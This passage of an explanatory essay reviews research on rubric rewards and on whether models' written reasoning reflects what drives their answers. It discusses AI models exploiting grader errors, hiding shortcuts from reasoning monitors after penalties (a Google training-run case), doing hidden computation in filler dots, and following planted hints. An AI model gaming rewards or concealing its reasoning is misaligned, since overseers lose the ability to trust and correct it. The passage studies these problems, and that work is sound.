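*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which covers questions about images, tries to prevent the grader's mistakes. If a criterion requires a specific value, the grader only extracts the response's value, without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. For the increase in the shops' lead, the grader would extract 1 from response A, 2 from C and nothing from B. If a criterion needs judgment, a model judge decides without seeing the image, so that it can't work out the answer itself and read it into the response.

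The researchers tested the grader on responses with deliberate faults. It wrongly passed 11.5% of responses that contained some reasoning but no final answer. That rate rose to 15.1% without the program and to 15.7% when the grader could see everything, including the right values. For responses designed to trick the grader, the three rates were 18.0%, 21.2% and 22.4%. Every version was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a test without deliberately faulty responses would not have shown the difference.

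These improvements are modest, and an 18% false-pass rate still leaves many grading errors for a model to exploit. But the improvements are some evidence that hiding the answer key helps when the grader only has to find a value. In training, the full method, which also includes gates on essential criteria, raised the average score over 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding the final answer alone.

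Dropout and a stricter grader cannot add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. The medical rubrics that made responses longer and less accurate already gave too much credit for adding content, so they would need heavier penalties for padding and false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest next experimenting with different weights for each kind of criterion and with added criteria that penalise specific faults.

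### Scoring private reasoning

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a rubric to the chain of thought itself. Their model attempts each problem several times and also writes criteria for judging the reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A second model decides which attempts meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates with getting the right answer (above 0.2) and some attempts meet it while others don't. The model earns rewards for meeting the criteria that count and for writing them. A criterion stops counting once every attempt meets it, so the rubric keeps changing as the model improves.

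The gains over training on answers alone were small. The eight-billion-parameter model went from 34.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 and from 32.5% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. The four-billion-parameter model stayed at 29.4% on AIME 2024. Accuracy also rose when the model was rewarded only for meeting the criteria, though the answer key still determined which criteria were kept.

A criterion can correlate with right answers without testing whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose a model tends to write "this is working well" when it is on the right track. A criterion that rewards that phrase would be kept because it correlates with right answers, and the model would learn to write the phrase in every attempt. The criterion would then stop counting because it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, but the model might keep writing the phrase. Sheng and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results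 don't show whether the reasoning became a less reliable record of what the model was doing.

People also use a model's private reasoning to catch it taking shortcuts, and training on that reasoning can make it less useful for this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed openly would have overestimated how well the penalty worked. Google cites this case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

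An absence criterion could have the same effect. A model can meet "The reasoning does not guess the answer" by working the answer out, or by guessing and not mentioning it. A grader that only reads the text can't always tell which happened, and leaving out the guess is often easier than working the answer out. Presence criteria carry a different risk. If private reasoning earns points for containing a check, the model may fill it with checks written for the grader.

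There is still a case for scoring private reasoning. On a hard problem, most of the working may be there, and a model that guesses in private can write a respectable solution afterwards. A rubric that doesn't cover the private text can't directly discourage the guess. But the Google result suggests that a penalty may discourage the model from admitting a guess more than from guessing, which would leave the developers knowing less than before.

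### Scoring only the visible solution

For most purposes, scoring only the visible solution seems better. The user reads that text and may need to defend it to others, so it makes sense to train the model to write it well. Leaving the private reasoning unscored also gives the model less reason to disguise it. Suppose a model thinks in private, "These graders like sceptical answers, so I'll say no," and then writes response A. Response A rightly gets full marks, and anyone who reads the private text can see the problem. If the rubric had scored the private text too, the model would have had a reason to leave that sentence out.

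Grading only the visible solution can still change the private reasoning. The same network writes both, so a habit that training strengthens in the solution, such as announcing a check without doing one, may also appear in the private reasoning. The reward can also affect the private reasoning directly. In the common training method that Xie and colleagues started from, one score adjusts the probability of everything the model wrote in its response. If that includes the private reasoning, whatever kind of reasoning tends to come before high-scoring solutions becomes more common, even though nobody graded it.

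Developers could reduce this second effect by applying the rubric score only to the visible solution and training the private reasoning on whether the final answer was right. This would adapt the method of Xie and colleagues, who apply each step's rubric score only to the text of that step. Habits learned in the visible solution could still spread to the private reasoning, because the same network produces both. The rubric experiments don't show how much this matters, because Xie and colleagues used models with separate private reasoning switched off, and the Qwen2.5 models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained don't have any.

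Developers can also grade private reasoning without using the grade as a reward, for example to see whether shortcuts become more common as the rubric score rises. But if they keep adjusting the training until the private reasoning shows no shortcuts, they are selecting for models that don't mention their shortcuts, which could have much the same effect as a penalty.

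## Does the model use the steps it writes?

Models write many steps that have little or no effect on their answers, and some of those steps are sound. By one measure, these *decorative steps* make up about 30% to 60% of the reasoning that three recent open models write on mathematics problems. Other measures give different results, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an effect. Reading the text seldom shows whether a particular step affected the answer, so a rubric score can't establish that a model used the reasoning it presents.

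### Two separate questions

A grader asks whether the text of a step supports the answer. Someone who studies the model can also ask whether the step affected the answer. Every combination occurs:

| | The step affects the answer | The step has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The text supports the answer** | A check that finds a sign error and raises the chance of the right answer from 52% to 94% | A correct second derivation of cot x, which the model's answer does not depend on |
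| **The text does not support the answer** | A row of dots that gives the model room to compute | "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" |

Both self-checks in the table come from one response to a geometry problem, which Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Like a progress score, their measure compares repeated completions from just before and just after each step. The remark about the problem setup didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In a later step, the model wondered in much the same tone about the coordinates of one point, and this led it to a sign error.

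In the cot x example, from Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron3-Nano had simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then correctly worked through it again. When the researchers altered numbers in this check, for example changing a 1 to a 4, the probability of cot x moved by less than one hundred-billionth.

### Dots that help a model compute

An empty step can affect an answer because a model computes at every position in its text, even where the text is meaningless, and later positions can use the result. Researchers test this by replacing the reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reviews earlier work and reports that, in 2023, filler made no difference to Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

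Pfau and colleagues then trained a tiny model to use the dots. The task was to determine whether a list contained three two-digit numbers whose tens digits and units digits each add up to a multiple of ten. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the list and the answer, but never solved the task reliably without them, even with five times as many training steps. The dots help because the task splits into small independent jobs, so the model can add up a different pair of numbers at each dot, all at the same time.

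The model needed special training for this, including examples with the pair sums written out. Dots also can't replace a long calculation in which each result depends on the one before, because with only dots the model can't write down an intermediate result and continue from it.

Some large open models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on questions such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" (slightly simplified here). The model has to find that da is 81 to reach the answer, 164. DeepSeek V3 was right 31% of the time when it had to answer at once and 61% with filler before the answer. Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 18% to 36%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on a task about letters and nothing on addition.

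To check whether the dots carried part of the calculation, the researchers copied the model's internal activity at the dots from one question into a matching question with different numbers. The first question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The researchers could also recover intermediate values, such as the 81, from the internal activity with 82% to 94% accuracy, even though the written steps were only dots.

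Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, and Pfau and colleagues suggest that repeating the question could do the same. So response B's platitudes may have helped the model reach its "no". A grader should still give them no credit, because they offer the shop chain no reason to believe that answer.

### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues measure a step's effect with what they call the *True-Thinking Score*. They calculate it like this:

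1. Let the model finish its reasoning, and record its answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off just after the step, add the words "The final result is", and read off the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. Do the same after shifting each number in the step by up to three. If the step has no numbers, delete it instead.
3. Make the same comparison again, this time with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too.
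4. Average the sizes of the two changes in probability, ignoring their direction.

As a formula:

> score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a model has written down both of the ten shops' leads, then writes "12 − 11 = 1", and eventually answers "no". The altered step might read "13 − 9 = 3". With invented probabilities for "no", the calculation looks like this:

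| Earlier steps | Original step | Altered step | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.16. When the earlier steps are intact, altering the subtraction has little effect (0.02), perhaps because the model can redo it from the line above. That comparison alone would make the step look nearly useless, but when the earlier figures are wrong too, the correct subtraction makes a large difference (0.30). The score ignores the direction of the change, so a step also counts as used if it makes the final answer less likely.

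Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, the kind of step that looks most substantive. They were mixed in with influential steps, so a reader can't find the influential ones by skipping to one part of the reasoning.

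Highly influential steps were rare. In an older model with seven billion parameters, 6.4% of the steps on harder contest problems scored above 0.3.

### Removing steps and steering the model

If low-scoring steps contribute little, a model should still answer accurately without them. Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super's reasoning and had the model answer from what was left. Deleting the lowest-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the individual scores, because two steps that can substitute for each other could both score low even though deleting both would lower accuracy.

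The researchers also trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 solutions without their lowest-scoring half. On new MATH problems, the model was right 88% of the time, as before, and its average reasoning shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper describes this as a 66% cut, but 66% is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for a difference inside the model. They averaged the internal activity at steps with very high scores and at steps that scored zero, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then found problems that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model got right even though one step contained planted wrong numbers, and added the direction to the activity at that step. At the layer where this worked best, 55% of the right answers became wrong, as if the model had started to rely on the bad step. Adding a random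 direction of the same size changed 4% of the answers.

Subtracting the direction should make a model disregard a step, but the evidence for this is weaker. When a bad step had misled the same model, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 56% of cases, while subtracting a random direction did so in 27%. For a Nemotron model on harder problems, the figures were 91% and 77%. Much of the recovery therefore seems to come from disturbing the bad step, whichever direction is subtracted.

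### Why a low score may not mean an unused step

The procedure leaves the question intact. If a model can work out 12 − 11 from the figures in the question, altering the written subtraction won't change its answer much, even if it relied on the written version the first time. The score therefore can't easily distinguish a step the model ignored from one it used but could have recomputed. Easy problems should produce more steps that the model can recompute, and MATH is now easy for the best models.

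Models are also good at recovering when their reasoning is disrupted. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open models partway through problems that all nine could solve. They inserted false facts, wrong steps or paragraphs from Wikipedia, then let the models continue. The models nearly always recovered, sometimes by writing more than twice as much as before. A model that notices an altered number and corrects it has taken the step into account, but its answer is the same as if it had ignored the step. When the True-Thinking Score is measured, the model must answer immediately, so it can't write out a correction, though it may still make a simple one silently.

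Demanding an immediate answer can also hide the influence of planning steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with letting the model continue reasoning after each step. With immediate answers, calculations appeared to matter most. When the model could continue, the most influential sentences were those that made a plan or went back on an earlier idea. A plan such as "compare the two quarters" has little effect on an immediate answer, but it can determine all the work that follows. The comparison covered only 20 responses from one model, but the reason for the difference applies to other models too.

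Changing numbers works much better for mathematics than for other subjects. Response A's suggestion that the ten shops may have better locations has no number to change, so the procedure would delete the sentence, which is a different and more drastic test. For everyday questions, Zhao and colleagues instead had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of the steps, such as a claim that train stations, not bookstores, "are designed to sell both books and periodicals". How much an answer changes then depends partly on how misleading GPT-5 made the sentence.

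The cut-off of 0.005 is also arbitrary. In the researchers' steering tests, steps that scored below 0.03 behaved much like steps that scored zero. A cut-off of 0.03 would classify many more steps as decorative without any change in the models.

Finally, the method needs the raw reasoning and the probability of each answer, which outsiders can get from open models but not from most leading closed ones. Altering a number in a summary of the reasoning does not test the original reasoning.

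### Other measures

There seems to be no full replication of the True-Thinking Score yet, but several 2026 studies address the same question with other methods. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They used only cases where reasoning had made the model much more confident. The model typically moved from uncertainty to its final answer in a single sentence, and the rest of its reasoning did not change that answer. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

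They then borrowed the idea of altering numbers. Altering half of the numbers before the turning point left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in only 27% of runs, compared with 72% for numbers after it. The difference may be exaggerated, because the test on earlier numbers also removed all the later text, which might have corrected the errors. Altering the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text affects the answer more than the paper suggests. Wrong numbers there can mislead a model even if the correct ones weren't helping it.

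The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could often do this almost from the start, well before the answer was clear from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's text and from its internal activity at a similar pace. Changes of mind and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted, though not reliably at the same moment. A "Wait" in the reasoning is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure at some point, but much weaker evidence that that sentence changed anything.

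Findings also differ on where the influential steps are. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in most of its tests, steps lose their influence after the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, possibly because late steps often state the answer, so altering their numbers amounts to telling the model a different answer.

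Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time from the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The test requires no probabilities from the model, so outsiders can run it on closed models, for a dollar or two per task. However, the results for Kimi-K2.5 show that testing single steps can establish little. On grade-school mathematics, the model was right 2% of the time without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the content of the steps doesn't matter, but it seems at least as likely that the sentences repeat enough of one another's content for the model to fill in any one that is missing.

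Some of the paper's other results are hard to believe. When OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, deleting one sentence of reasoning changed its answer 88% of the time, and shuffling the sentences changed it 91% of the time. The paper calls this genuine reasoning. But the model had only two possible answers and could still read the review, so this looks more like a bad response to edited prompts.

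Resampling, which Du and colleagues used on the geometry problem, avoids edited text because the model continues only from its own words. But a step scores zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. If a model compares the two quarters in every attempt at the shop question, the comparison gets no credit, even if it is necessary. Du and colleagues accept this weakness and recommend the measure for problems that a model only sometimes solves.

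They also tested whether a reader can pick out the influential steps. In one small model's solutions, fewer than 2% of the steps clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than ten percentage points. Model judges that read the text did better than chance at finding these steps, but the best judge reached only a ninth of the score achievable given the noise in the measurements. Specially trained judges reached about half of the achievable score on wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on right ones. So a grader mostly can't tell from the text whether a step meets a criterion like "this step contributed to the model's answer".

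### What a rubric score still means

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model that can do this has less need for the steps it writes for the user. Even when a model reasons in writing, it often settles on an answer in its private reasoning before it begins the visible solution. Most of the visible solution, which is usually the text a rubric scores, may then play no part in reaching the answer.

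A rubric score can still judge how well a response justifies its answer. Response A deserves full marks even if the model didn't use the subtraction to reach its answer, because the shop chain can check the argument for itself. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem years before finding the proof, and the proof is just as good.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 personal stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly. When the prompt included a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The model wrote out its reasoning with and without the hint, but the share of responses with at least one step that clearly affected the verdict was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. A rubric could fairly assess how well such a response argues for its verdict, but a high score would not mean that the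 argument had produced the verdict.

The shop chain could learn more by asking again with an earlier lead of only 2%. If the model still answers "no" with the same confidence, it was probably not relying on the comparison in response A. If its answer changes, the answer depends on the figures, though perhaps not through the written subtraction.

It would be a mistake to deduct points from a visible solution because its steps are decorative. A correct check that comes too late to change the model's answer can still change the reader's mind or show the reader where to look for a mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their score as a training reward, so that models write fewer steps that have little effect on the answer. For private reasoning, this could save compute.
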